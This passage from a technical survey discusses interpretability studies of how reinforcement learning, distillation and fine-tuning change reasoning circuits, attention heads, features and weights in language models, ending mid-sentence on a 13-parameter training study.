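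All nine heads in the table are among the 5% that attend most to the empty block. Three heads picked at random from one model would include 0.1 such heads on average. But attention to the block does not determine the effect. In the 8B model, 64% of L4H23's attention goes to the block, more than for any other head, yet L4H23 is not among the top three by effect.

The heads' effects are not additive. The effects of the three heads listed for the 8B model sum to 87%, but copying all three together might not produce 87% of the shift. The effects of all the heads tested sum to 250% in the 8B model and −40% in the 1.7B model, where one head has an effect of −35%.

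Individual heads' scores can sum to more than 100% when one head reads another's output. Suppose training changes only head A, and a later head B reads A's output and passes the change on. Copying A's new output into the original model produces the whole shift, because B responds to it. Copying only B's new output also produces the whole shift. Each head therefore scores 100%, even though training did not change B's weights.

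### Where the change comes from

L18H19 could be like head B, so its patching effect shows that the change passes through this head, but not that it starts there.

The researchers looked for the source by splitting the change in what each attention or MLP block writes to the residual stream. If $W_0$ is the block's original output matrix, $\Delta W$ is the change to it, and $x$ and $x'$ are the matrix's inputs in the original and trained models, then

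$$\text{change in output}=(W_0x'-W_0x)+\Delta W\,x'$$

The first term, in which old weights act on new inputs, accounts for more than 99% of the shift along $\mathbf v$. These new inputs could come from changes elsewhere in the network or in L18H19 itself. The input to an attention block's output matrix already contains the results of the heads' queries, keys and values, so a change to L18H19's own query weights would count as a new input. The researchers note that the split cannot distinguish reused computation from new computation.

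They also applied parts of the weight update separately to the 8B model. Changing only the output matrices raised accuracy from 0.189 to 0.250, changing only the other matrices raised it to 0.343, and the full update raised it to 0.431. The other matrices include the MLPs' input matrices as well as the query, key and value matrices, and both partial tests cover every layer. Applying only L18H19's weight changes to the original model would test more directly where the change starts.

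It is also unclear what L18H19 does differently after training, because the attention shares in the table come from the original models. The head might now attend less to the empty block, or it might attend just as much but write something different.

### What the head explains

This design compares two sets of weights much more cleanly than the one Park and colleagues used, because both models read identical tokens. Any difference in a head's output therefore comes from training and not from the opening words of an answer. The held-out answers show that the result is stable across texts. The researchers trained each model size only once, so they couldn't test whether it is also stable across training runs.

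Reinforcement learning changed how strongly the model follows an instruction not to think, and L18H19 already read the empty block before that training, so the result is not evidence of a new reasoning head. Of the possible meanings of "a new circuit emerged", the result best fits old components acting in new situations. It may not carry over to models such as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which have no thinking switch for a head to read.

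The drift also occurs without reinforcement learning. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that trains a model with thinking off to match a copy of itself with thinking on. The copy also sees a reference solution, but this barely changed its predictions, and most of the reported gain came from transferring the thinking style. Nobody has yet tested whether L18H19 carries the drift in that case too.

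### Accuracy and generated answers

In the head experiments, the models only read recorded answers, so the study does not test whether any single head affects accuracy or generated text.

The researchers tested accuracy by swapping the eight-dimensional thinking component of the activations, at all layers but the last, while the 8B model wrote its answers. With two attempts at each of the 90 problems, the original model got 34 of 180 answers right and the trained model got 74. Giving the trained model the original component lowered its score to 44, which removes 75% of the gain. Swapping eight directions that capture the most general variation in the activations lowered it only to 65, and swapping eight random directions left it at 75. If the answers were independent, the gap between 44 and 65 would be about 2.4 standard errors.

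In the opposite direction, the trained model's component raised the original model's score from 34 to 54. The general-variation control raised it to 44, and a difference of ten answers could be due to chance.

These results support a link between the thinking component and accuracy, but L18H19's 44% measures patching's effect on movement along a single direction, not a share of the accuracy gain. Swapping only the single thinking direction in the trained model lowered the score from 74 to 65, or 22% of the gain, which is about one standard error from no effect.

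*Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) suggests that the true figure for one direction may be higher. Its scores are much less noisy because Liu and Honavar sampled 16 answers to each of 120 competition problems. They calculated how far training had moved a model along its thinking direction and subtracted that amount at layer 20 as the model generated text. This removed 42% to 79% of the accuracy gain in nine trained models, and about half in those trained with GRPO. Subtracting along a random direction had almost no effect. Their thinking direction also reflects differences in wording, because they computed it from separate answers written in each mode.

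To measure what L18H19 contributes to accuracy, researchers would have to restore its original output in the trained model during generation and count how many of the 40 extra correct answers disappear.

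## Reasoning features the model had before training

Reinforcement learning changed what L18H19 passes on, but the head already read the empty block before training. Other researchers have looked for similar reuse in behaviours such as tracking objects and abandoning a wrong approach. Some of them studied supervised fine-tuning or distillation, so their results may not apply to reinforcement learning.

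### A circuit that survives supervised fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared circuits for entity tracking, the ability to remember which object is where. The prompts place seven objects in seven labelled boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q...") and end with "Box F contains the", and the model has to name the object.

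The models tested were Meta's LLaMA-7B and three models trained from it with SFT. Vicuna-7B was trained on users' conversations with a chatbot, while Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were trained on the same synthetic arithmetic problems. Goat-7B's training used LoRA, and FLoat-7B's updated all the weights. Training on arithmetic raised accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%, even though the arithmetic problems had nothing to do with boxes.

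In LLaMA-7B, the researchers found a circuit of 72 heads, counting a head separately at each token position where it matters. It works in four steps:

1. Five structure readers gather information at the place where the prompt first mentions the queried box.
2. Twenty position detectors, acting at the box label in the question, work out the position of the right object in the list.
3. Seven position transmitters carry this position to the last token.
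4. Forty value fetchers use it to attend to the object and copy its name to the output.

To check that the heads in the middle steps carry a position, the researchers patched in activations from a prompt with different boxes and objects. If the question in that prompt was about its third box, the model output the third object in the original prompt's list.

They then ran each model with only the circuit's heads active and all other heads fixed at their average output. The last column shows the results of the same test on a second circuit, which they extracted from Goat-7B.

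| Model | Accuracy with all heads (%) | LLaMA-7B's circuit only (72 heads) | Goat-7B's circuit only (175 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 66 | 66 | 77 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67 | 65 | 76 |
| Goat-7B | 82 | 73 | 81 |
| FLoat-7B | 82 | 72 | 79 |

In each fine-tuned model, the circuit from LLaMA-7B alone reaches 88% to 97% of the full model's accuracy, while random circuits of the same size score close to zero. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances an existing mechanism. However, these percentages include the accuracy that LLaMA-7B had before fine-tuning. The old circuit accounts for only 7 of the 16 percentage points that Goat-7B gained.

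Goat-7B's circuit contains 54 of the original 72 heads in the same roles, plus 121 others. Many of those 121 would be emergent heads by Park and colleagues' definition. But LLaMA-7B scores 77% with only Goat-7B's circuit active, compared with 66% with only its own, so at least some of the extra heads could already help with the task before fine-tuning. The circuits also differ in size partly because the researchers who found them chose how many heads to keep. Path patching, which they used to rank the heads, sets no cutoff, and before pruning they kept 90 heads for LLaMA-7B and 200 for Goat-7B.

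In a final experiment, copying only the value fetcher heads' outputs from Goat-7B into LLaMA-7B raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy to Goat-7B's. These heads act last, so their outputs may carry improvements from earlier heads. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also helped substantially, which suggests that some of the improvement began earlier.

### A direction that triggers backtracking after distillation

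Entity tracking needs only one output token, while backtracking, in which a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another, happens over a long solution. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies backtracking in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The second model came from the first by distillation, without reinforcement learning of its own.

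Both models processed the same 300 reasoning traces, which the distilled model had written. GPT-4o marked where the traces backtrack. For each model, the researchers averaged the residual stream at layer 10 over the tokens 8 to 13 places before each backtrack, then subtracted the average over comparable positions in all the traces. This gave them one steering vector per model, a direction they could add to a model's activations as it generates text.

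The starting model's vector is similar to the distilled model's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 means the same direction). Adding either vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, and the two worked about equally well. Neither vector made the starting model backtrack.

Ward and colleagues compared the vector with several other changes to the activations, including random noise, the average activation, and vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem. None had as large an effect, although noise also produced some extra "wait" tokens. Ward and colleagues also multiplied the vector by the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits, and found that the starting model's vector does not directly make "wait" or "but" more likely, so later layers must turn it into those words.

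They conclude that distillation repurposed a representation that existed before training by changing how the later layers respond to it. The same push on that representation now has a different result, so the change is more than an old component being used in a new situation.

The starting model may respond to the vector more than the word counts suggest. Suppose the vector multiplies the odds of "wait" by ten in both models. If the distilled model would otherwise write it 1% of the time, it now writes it about 9% of the time. If the starting model would otherwise write it once in a million tokens, it now writes it once in 100,000, which is still too rare to notice. Comparing the log-probability of "wait" in both models on the same text would show whether the later layers differ.

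The starting model's vector also comes from reading another model's reasoning. It shows that Llama-3.1-8B can represent that a passage is about to backtrack, but this representation might rarely occur when the model generates its own text. The direction is also active in many places where no backtracking follows, and inactive in some where it does. Ward and colleagues therefore think it is one of several signals, and they present their result, which covers only this model, as an existence proof.

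### Steering the starting model at chosen tokens

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a starting model can reason like its trained version if something else determines when it takes each kind of step. They used nine pairs of starting and trained models. Four of the trained models come from Open-Reasoner-Zero, which applied reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models. Another four were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning.

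Their method has three stages:

1. They average the trained model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning and train a very small SAE on the averages. Each of its 5 to 15 features becomes a category of reasoning step, which another language model labels.
2. The starting model reads the trained model's solutions. Wherever the two models predict different next tokens, the researchers train a steering vector for the current category so that the starting model predicts the trained model's token. A small network learns how strongly to apply the vector.
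3. The two models then solve new problems together as a hybrid. If they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the SAE reads the trained model's activations and picks a category, and the starting model writes the token with that category's vector added.

The share of the gap recovered is

$$\frac{\text{hybrid}-\text{starting}}{\text{trained}-\text{starting}}$$

where each term is an accuracy. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the average share recovered over this set, GSM8K and another sample of competition problems.

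| Trained model | Training | Starting (%) | Hybrid (%) | Trained (%) | Average gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | RL | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | RL | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 81% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | RL | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 62% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 68% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Distillation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | −2% |
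| R1-Distill 8B | Distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | −3% |
| R1-Distill 14B | Distillation | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 19% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 20% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 20% |

The reinforcement learning pairs average 76%. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distillation, which matches the average of their results only if it includes QwQ-32B. The four distilled pairs alone average about 8%.

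The comparison at 32 billion parameters is the most informative because all three trained models started from Qwen2.5-32B and improved on it by similar amounts. On MATH500, steering added 20.7 points for the model trained only with reinforcement learning and 5.4 for each of the other two.

For the reinforcement learning pairs, the hybrid steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. In the earlier substitution experiment, inserting the trained model's own tokens at about 4% of positions recovered most of a GRPO gain. In the hybrid, the starting model has to produce the tokens itself, so the result is better evidence of what its weights can do.

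Venhoff and colleagues checked each ingredient on the 1.5B and 32B reinforcement learning pairs, where the full method recovers about 77% of the gap on MATH500 and GSM8K:

| Change to the method | Gap recovered, 1.5B and 32B |
|---|---|
| A random category at each steered token | 20% to 28% |
| Random vectors, correct categories | −28% and −13% |
| Random vectors and random categories | −8% and −1% |
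| Correct vectors at random positions | −8% and 28% |

Timing matters, as the title claims, but the 32B model keeps over a third of its gain when the steering happens at random positions.

The researchers also argue that so few vectors, used so rarely, cannot carry the answers, but their limited use doesn't quite rule it out. In a 500-token solution with 6% of tokens steered, 30 choices among 15 categories could carry up to $30\times\log_2 15\approx117$ bits, and a three-digit answer needs only about 10. The vectors are unlikely to encode answers this way, but the trained model reads the problem and every step, so its choices may reflect progress on the solution that the starting model has not made.

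#### What learning when to reason would involve

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. The high recovery after reinforcement learning is good evidence for the first claim, which also fits the synthetic arithmetic experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue. In those experiments, post-training brought real gains in reasoning only if pretraining had established the basic skills.

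The second half is weaker, because low recovery has several possible causes. The researchers acknowledge that their vectors may not capture what distillation changed. A distilled model also adopts DeepSeek-R1's wording, and a few vectors might not reproduce that wording even where the reasoning behind it existed before distillation.

The results for R1-Distill 8B fit what Ward and colleagues found in the same pair of models. In their experiments, steering did not make Llama-3.1-8B backtrack, and the hybrid did not solve more problems than Llama-3.1-8B alone. Distillation may therefore keep an old representation but change how the model uses it.

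Learning when to act may also require new circuitry. A model has to detect that its last result looks wrong before it can decide to check it. In the hybrid, the trained model does all of this detection. The experiment shows that the starting model can carry out many of the steps when prompted, but not whether reinforcement learning built the detector from new components or old ones.

### Features during GRPO on Tic-Tac-Toe

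*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, a Tic-Tac-Toe study by Aishik Nagar and Cheston Tan, follows a model's features through reinforcement learning. The game has only 5,478 reachable boards, so a program can compute the best moves for each and label every board exactly.

The researchers used GRPO to train instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The reward gave equal weight to a legal move, the right format and a correct answer. With training, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from choosing the best move 8% of the time to 72%. It did almost as well on boards it had not trained on, so it had not simply memorised the training boards.

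#### Which properties stand out

They trained SAEs on ordinary web text and used them to encode the model's activations at the last token of each prompt. They then compressed the resulting activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for drawing maps that keep similar points together. For each property of the board, they measured how well the main axis of the map separates its groups. The F-statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them:

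$$F=\frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar x_g-\bar x)^2/(G-1)}{\sum_g\sum_{i\in g}(x_i-\bar x_g)^2/(N-G)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of board $i$ on the axis, $\bar x_g$ is the mean of group $g$, which has $n_g$ boards, and $\bar x$ is the overall mean. There are $G$ groups and $N$ boards. If a property is unrelated to the axis, $F$ is about 1.

The table gives the values for layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Property | Before GRPO | Midway | After GRPO |
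|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5285 | 366 | 316 |
| Game progress (early, middle or late) | 274 | 1686 | 2330 |
| Strategic situation (such as "must block") | 82 | 181 | 194 |
| Symmetry group | 26 | 9 | 12 |

The first two rows are easier to interpret as shares of the variation along the axis. The share explained by turn fell from 49% to 5%, while the share explained by game progress rose from 9% to 46%. Turn is prominent again in later layers of the trained model, with an $F$ of 5,484 at layer 24.

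Nagar and Tan conclude that GRPO made the model rely more on information already in the prompt, and did not teach it strategy. The symmetry row is weaker evidence than it looks, because $F$ depends on the number of groups. Tic-Tac-Toe has 765 symmetry groups, and if the test used all of them, an $F$ of 12 would mean that they explain about two-thirds of the variation. Much of that would come from turn and progress, which are the same for every board in a group. The model's moves are better evidence that it ignores symmetry, since it chose matching moves on only about 57% of pairs of boards that are rotations or reflections of each other.

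The map may also exaggerate the change. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the measurement without SAEs or t-SNE, using the direction in which the raw activations vary most. The share explained by turn fell from 0.151 to 0.062, but the share explained by progress stayed near 0.20. This confirms that turn came to explain less, but doesn't support the finding that progress came to explain more.

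#### Which properties a probe can read

A property can become less prominent while the model still represents it well. Nagar and Tan therefore trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from the raw activations. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a board with the property above one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Turn and progress both scored 1.00 before and after GRPO. Strategic situation scored 0.686 before and 0.684 after, and a more flexible probe did not show a rise either. Turn and strategy showed no change in any of the three models, although the shift on the map was clear only in the 1.5B model.

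The model plays far better after training, even though a probe recovers no more information about strategy than before. The model may be using the same information better, or computing its strategy after the last prompt token, while it writes its reasoning.

#### Where the move is decided

To find where the model chooses a move, the researchers made 100 pairs of boards that differ by one moved piece and have different best moves. Without intervention, the trained model chose the other board's best move in 10 cases. When the researchers copied in the other board's activations at the answer position in layer 25 of 28, the model chose that move in 66 cases. Copying from an unrelated board transferred that board's best move in 12 cases, and copying activations at layers 13, 17 or 21 changed nothing.

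By layer 25, the answer position contains the decision. Earlier layers may still matter even though patching them failed, because the information about the board may still be at other tokens, which the patch does not change.

Nagar and Tan also pushed the activations along the direction that separates one player's turn from the other's. The model never switched to the other player's move tokens at any of six layers, so a property can dominate a layer's activations without controlling the output.

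The researchers acknowledge that they read activations only at the last prompt token, in 11 of the 28 layers and every 300 training steps, and that they tested only properties they had chosen or found in the clusters. They would miss a reasoning circuit that operates while the model writes its solution. The unchanged probe scores therefore cannot rule out such circuits, which matter most to whether reinforcement learning adds new mechanisms.

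### Reasoning or wording

A feature that is active during reasoning may be responding only to words common in written reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models, including the distilled Llama model that Ward and colleagues used.

Under one test, a feature counts as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three conditions. It must respond more to reasoning than to other text, stay inactive on non-reasoning text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and remain active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

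In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from ordinary web text. They found the tokens that activated each feature most. Inserting a few of these tokens into the web text activated 45% to 90% of the features. These percentages include small effects, and they use the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens, which makes them higher. In the 14 combinations reported in the main text, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect.

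For each feature that passed, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what pattern it detects. Over up to ten rounds per feature, it then wrote non-reasoning text that should activate the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. None of the 248 features tested this way met the researchers' definition of a reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

#### Why sparsity may favour words

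Ma and colleagues also explain mathematically why an SAE might prefer such phrases. They describe an activation as a fixed cue, such as "wait", plus a part that varies with the content of the reasoning:

$$\mathbf h=a\,\mathbf v_1+b\,\mathbf g$$

The cue always lies along one direction, $\mathbf v_1$, while $\mathbf g$ is spread randomly over $k-1$ other directions. An SAE's training loss includes a penalty $\lambda$ on the size of each feature it uses. In this simplified setting, the penalty shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero.

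Suppose $a=b=1$, $\lambda=0.5$ and the varying part covers 100 directions. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75. The varying part has the same total size as the cue, but its typical coordinate is 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.25. The theorem implies that, on average, less than 1.5% of the varying part's squared size remains. The SAE therefore keeps the cue word but loses most of the reasoning, even though the activation contained both.

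This models one step in an idealised SAE, so it shows only that the bias is possible. The definition of a reasoning feature is also strict. Once a model writes "wait", the word is part of its input at every later step, so a feature that responds to the word could still be part of how the model reasons. An opponent with ten attempts may also find exceptions to almost any feature. Running the same search on features with well-established meanings would show how many of them pass.

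#### Larger units and stronger tests

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) comes closest to a reply. It trains SAEs on chunks of text instead of single tokens, then tests them on passages that still backtrack but no longer contain the words that usually signal it. One chunk-level SAE detected 66% of these passages, while two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. This supports Ma and colleagues' view of token-level SAEs, but suggests that chunk-level SAEs can capture more than wording.

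*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) also uses larger units. Its features are at least 10% better at predicting whether a reasoning step is correct than always guessing the more common answer. Correct and incorrect steps may also differ in wording, so prediction alone does not show that the features track reasoning.

A drop in performance after a feature is removed doesn't prove that the model used the feature for reasoning. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) suppressed features tied to a thinking mode and found that the model also almost stopped putting its final answers in the required box. If the grader requires the box, measured accuracy will collapse whether or not the reasoning has changed.

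The objection affects each study of reuse differently. The vector that Ward and colleagues found does not directly promote "wait", but they still judged its effect mainly by counting such words. Venhoff and colleagues measured accuracy, so their hybrid results would hold even if some categories track phrases, though category names such as checking a result would be misleading. The Tic-Tac-Toe properties come from the rules of the game, so nobody had to infer them from the model's style.

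### From a direction to a circuit

A direction describes information at one place in a model, but a circuit also includes the components that write this information and those that use it. Suppose attention head A writes a signal marking a possible mistake before training, and head B writes the same signal afterwards. The direction is unchanged and steering along it works just as well, but the circuit has changed. The components that use the signal could also change while the direction stays the same, as Ward and colleagues suspect happened in distillation.

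Steering also tests only whether a signal is enough to produce a behaviour. To test whether the model needs the signal, researchers have to remove it while the model writes.

Researchers could find the circuit behind a direction by measuring how much each head and MLP contributes to it in both models, then patching the connections from those components to later ones. The experiment on L18H19 did part of this by linking one head to a thinking direction. Prakash and colleagues traced both the components that write information and those that read it, but only for a one-word answer and after SFT. None of the studies of reuse has yet traced both for a reasoning step in a model trained with reinforcement learning.

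## OLMo 3: a change spread across the whole model

The studies of reuse mostly compared models before and after one kind of training. *Ghost Heads Across Training*, a study on the ICML 2026 conference site, follows the attention heads of OLMo-3-7B from pretraining through reinforcement learning. It concludes that reinforcement learning shifted the whole model rather than reorganising individual circuits. The abstract gives no figures and only names its tests, so it doesn't show how large the effects are.

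OLMo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, describes three stages of base training: general pretraining, mid-training on targeted data, and an extension to longer texts. Most versions then go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but the RL-Zero version goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, so differences between these two models cannot come from SFT or distillation. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), recommends RL-Zero for experiments because it reaches reasonable performance faster, and with much less computation, than DAPO, a common reinforcement learning recipe.

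The ghost-heads study examines how a model that can solve a problem learns to solve it reliably. On arithmetic, GSM8K and MATH500, OLMo's pass@32 levelled off during pretraining, while pass@1 stayed much lower. Closing such a gap doesn't have to raise pass@32 much. For example, raising a model's accuracy on a question from 10% to 90% would add 80 points to pass@1 but only 3 to pass@32.

### Greedy and distributional patching

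The study patches activations and measures the result in two ways. A greedy metric uses only the model's most likely token, while a distributional metric uses the probabilities of all tokens.

Suppose two problems both have the right answer "7", and the researcher copies one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run. The corrupted run's distance from the clean run is then half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

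| Run | "7" | "8" | Other tokens | First choice | Distance from clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, both problems | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 7 | 0 |
| Problem A, corrupted | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 8 | 0.51 |
| Problem A, head patched | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 7 | 0.49 |
| Problem B, corrupted | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Problem B, head patched | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.48 |

On problem A, the patch makes the right answer the model's top choice, so a greedy metric counts it as a full recovery. But the patch closes only 4% of the distance to the clean run and would add about two correct answers per hundred samples. On problem B, the greedy metric shows no recovery, even though the patch closes 40% of the distance and would add 32 correct answers per hundred.

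The two kinds of measure can also differ in real models. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* reports that, in one multiplication problem, patching a group of heads raised the probability of the target token from 19.3% to 49.0%. The model's output distribution still differed from the clean run's, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.22. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1 in bits or 0.69 in nats.

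### Ghost heads

In OLMo-3-7B, the two metrics agree on most components. The exceptions, which the study calls ghost heads, are attention heads with high greedy recovery but almost no effect on the distribution. A researcher using only the greedy metric would include them in the circuit, even though they barely change how often the model samples the right answer.

Ghost heads peak when the training objective changes, then decay within each phase. The two metrics stop disagreeing during mid-training, as the effects of patching concentrate in a few heads that score high on both. The study reports the same pattern in three model families.

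Near-ties like problem A could explain this pattern. If a change of training data leaves a model giving two answers nearly equal probability on many problems, even a head with a weak effect can change which answer ranks first. As the gap between the answers widens, that effect becomes too small to change the ranking, and the ghost head disappears even though the head itself has not changed. Researchers could test this by excluding problems on which the corrupted run is nearly tied.

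RL-Zero raised pass@1 and left pass@32 unchanged, and ghost heads did not return. Their absence is surprising if they peak whenever the objective changes, because switching from predicting text to earning a reward is a large change. One possible reason is that the model trains on its own answers, which keeps its predictions closer to where they started. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen model on science questions and found that methods using the model's own samples reached the same accuracy as methods using fixed examples, while changing its output distribution much less. A brief peak could also have fallen between two checkpoints.

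The absence of ghost heads is compatible with the turnover Park and colleagues saw during GRPO. They ranked heads with a single continuous score, so a head could enter or leave their circuit without being a ghost head.

### Two tests of a diffuse change

The study bases its conclusion about RL-Zero on two tests, noise sensitivity and verifier reranking.

A noise test typically adds random noise to a model's weights or activations and measures how much performance falls. If the gain from reinforcement learning depended on three heads, adding noise to those heads should remove most of it, while equal noise elsewhere should do little. If the gain is spread across the model, no small group of heads should matter much more than the others. But redundancy could produce the same result, as with the two interchangeable heads of the toy model. The test must also be run on the base model for comparison,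 because noise in an important head can damage skills the model had before reinforcement learning.

Verifier reranking normally means sampling several answers from a model, scoring them with a separate checker and keeping the best. If the base model with reranking matches RL-Zero, then better selection among the base model's answers can produce a gain as large as RL-Zero's. This would support the view that reinforcement learning made existing solutions more likely. With a perfect checker, though, the accuracy of the best of 32 answers equals pass@32, so the test adds information only if the checker is imperfect or chooses from fewer samples.

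Reranking also cannot show where in the model the change happened. A single head that raised the probability of sound solutions could produce the same improvement as thousands of small changes. The evidence that the change is spread across the model therefore comes mainly from the noise test and the patching results.

Pass@32 stayed steady, but if it was already close to 100% after pretraining, it had almost no room to rise. The model could then have learned new methods for these problems without raising it. Harder problems, which the base model fails in all 32 attempts, would be a better test.

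The study also introduces answer-token patching for multi-step reasoning problems. The name suggests that this method keeps the written reasoning fixed and measures only the answer. If so, it would miss heads that improve accuracy by changing what the model writes, and their contribution could look like part of a change spread across the model.

In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, a single head, L18H19, accounted for much of a shift towards thinking. But OLMo's base model has no thinking switch for a head to respond to, and the ghost-heads study tests for effects on answers rather than a shift towards thinking.

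### How many weights change

A shift across the whole model may not require changes to most of its weights. In the public models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared, reinforcement learning changed less than a third of the weights, while SFT changed at least 85%. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning like OLMo's RL-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after about 8,000 steps.

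Their sample includes two of the pairs in which Zhang and colleagues found stronger and more evenly spread connections. In the DeepSeek-Math pair, 68.5% of the weights stayed the same, as did 80.8% in the Mistral pair. The connection scores changed broadly in both pairs even though most of the weights did not change.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs from the start, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. With PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, the restricted model scored 72.2% on MATH500 and the fully trained one scored 69.8%. Updating the other weights was evidently unnecessary for the gain, although the researchers needed a full run to find out which ones to freeze.

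They think the main cause is that the model already gives the training text a high probability, so learning from it requires little change. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the model's weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged.

#### Changes too small to store

Numerical precision is a simpler explanation for these counts. Most models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. Stored values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, $3\times10^{-6}$, the Adam optimiser moves a weight by roughly 0.000003 per step. A weight that starts exactly on a stored value needs about 20 steps in the same direction before it rounds to the next one. If the steps partly cancel out, the stored weight may never change.

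Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in float32, a 32-bit format with much finer spacing. The models performed identically, but the sparsity disappeared. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, examined individual steps of GRPO in five models from three families. About 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the stored values did not change. A single step is visible in bfloat16 only if it exceeds roughly

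$$\frac{|w|}{256}$$

where $w$ is the weight. The training software usually keeps a float32 copy in which small steps accumulate, so some of them become visible later.

The original count could also miss real changes in small weights, because Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than $10^{-5}$. Near 0.0005, for example, bfloat16 values are only about 0.000004 apart, so a weight can move by two stored values and still count as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted with a tolerance that scales with the size of the weight and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model with an unusually long run of more than 3,000 steps, which changed most of its weights.

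Rounding therefore explains why so many weight changes are recorded as exactly zero, but not why the changes are so small. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute their size to the low learning rate, which cannot go much higher because their GRPO runs became unstable above about $5\times10^{-6}$. Training in float32 works just as well without sparsity, so reinforcement learning does not need to limit its changes to a few weights to be effective.

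### Where the changes fall

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the updates look sparser, but argue that the pretrained model also influences which weights change. They compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In the query matrix of one middle layer, 58% of the weights changed in either of two runs were changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along rows or columns.

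They also used singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits each weight matrix into separate directions and ranks them by how much the matrix amplifies them. Reinforcement learning left the strongest directions and their strengths almost unchanged, while SFT altered them much more. One comparison used SFT and reinforcement learning models that came from the same 14-billion-parameter base model and did about equally well at mathematics, so the contrast does not simply reflect a difference in how much the models learned.

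For individual weights, the evidence is harder to separate from the effects of rounding. Zhu and colleagues call a weight principal if it is among the largest after they rebuild the matrix from only its strongest directions. Reinforcement learning changed fewer principal weights than expected by chance, and more small weights. But principal weights tend to be large, and bfloat16 rounds away bigger changes in large weights than in small ones. The effect grew when the researchers excluded small principal weights, but rounding alone would also cause this. A fairer test would compare principal weights with other weights of the same size.

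The researchers also rotated or reordered the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. After reinforcement learning, the updates in those layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run only as much as chance would predict, while the overlap in untouched layers stayed high. This shows the pattern depends on how the pretrained weights are arranged. It does not rule out rounding as an explanation, because a rotation also changes which weights are large.

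Training runs can change the same weights in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compares the directions of the updates and reports that reinforcement learning models, unlike SFT models, do not converge along shared principal directions. This is compatible with an overlap in which weights change, because that overlap does not account for the sign or size of each change.

### Learning with 13 parameters

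Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, limited the amount of learning directly. They froze all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used GRPO to train only a few extra numbers, which adjust each weight matrix $W$ as follows:

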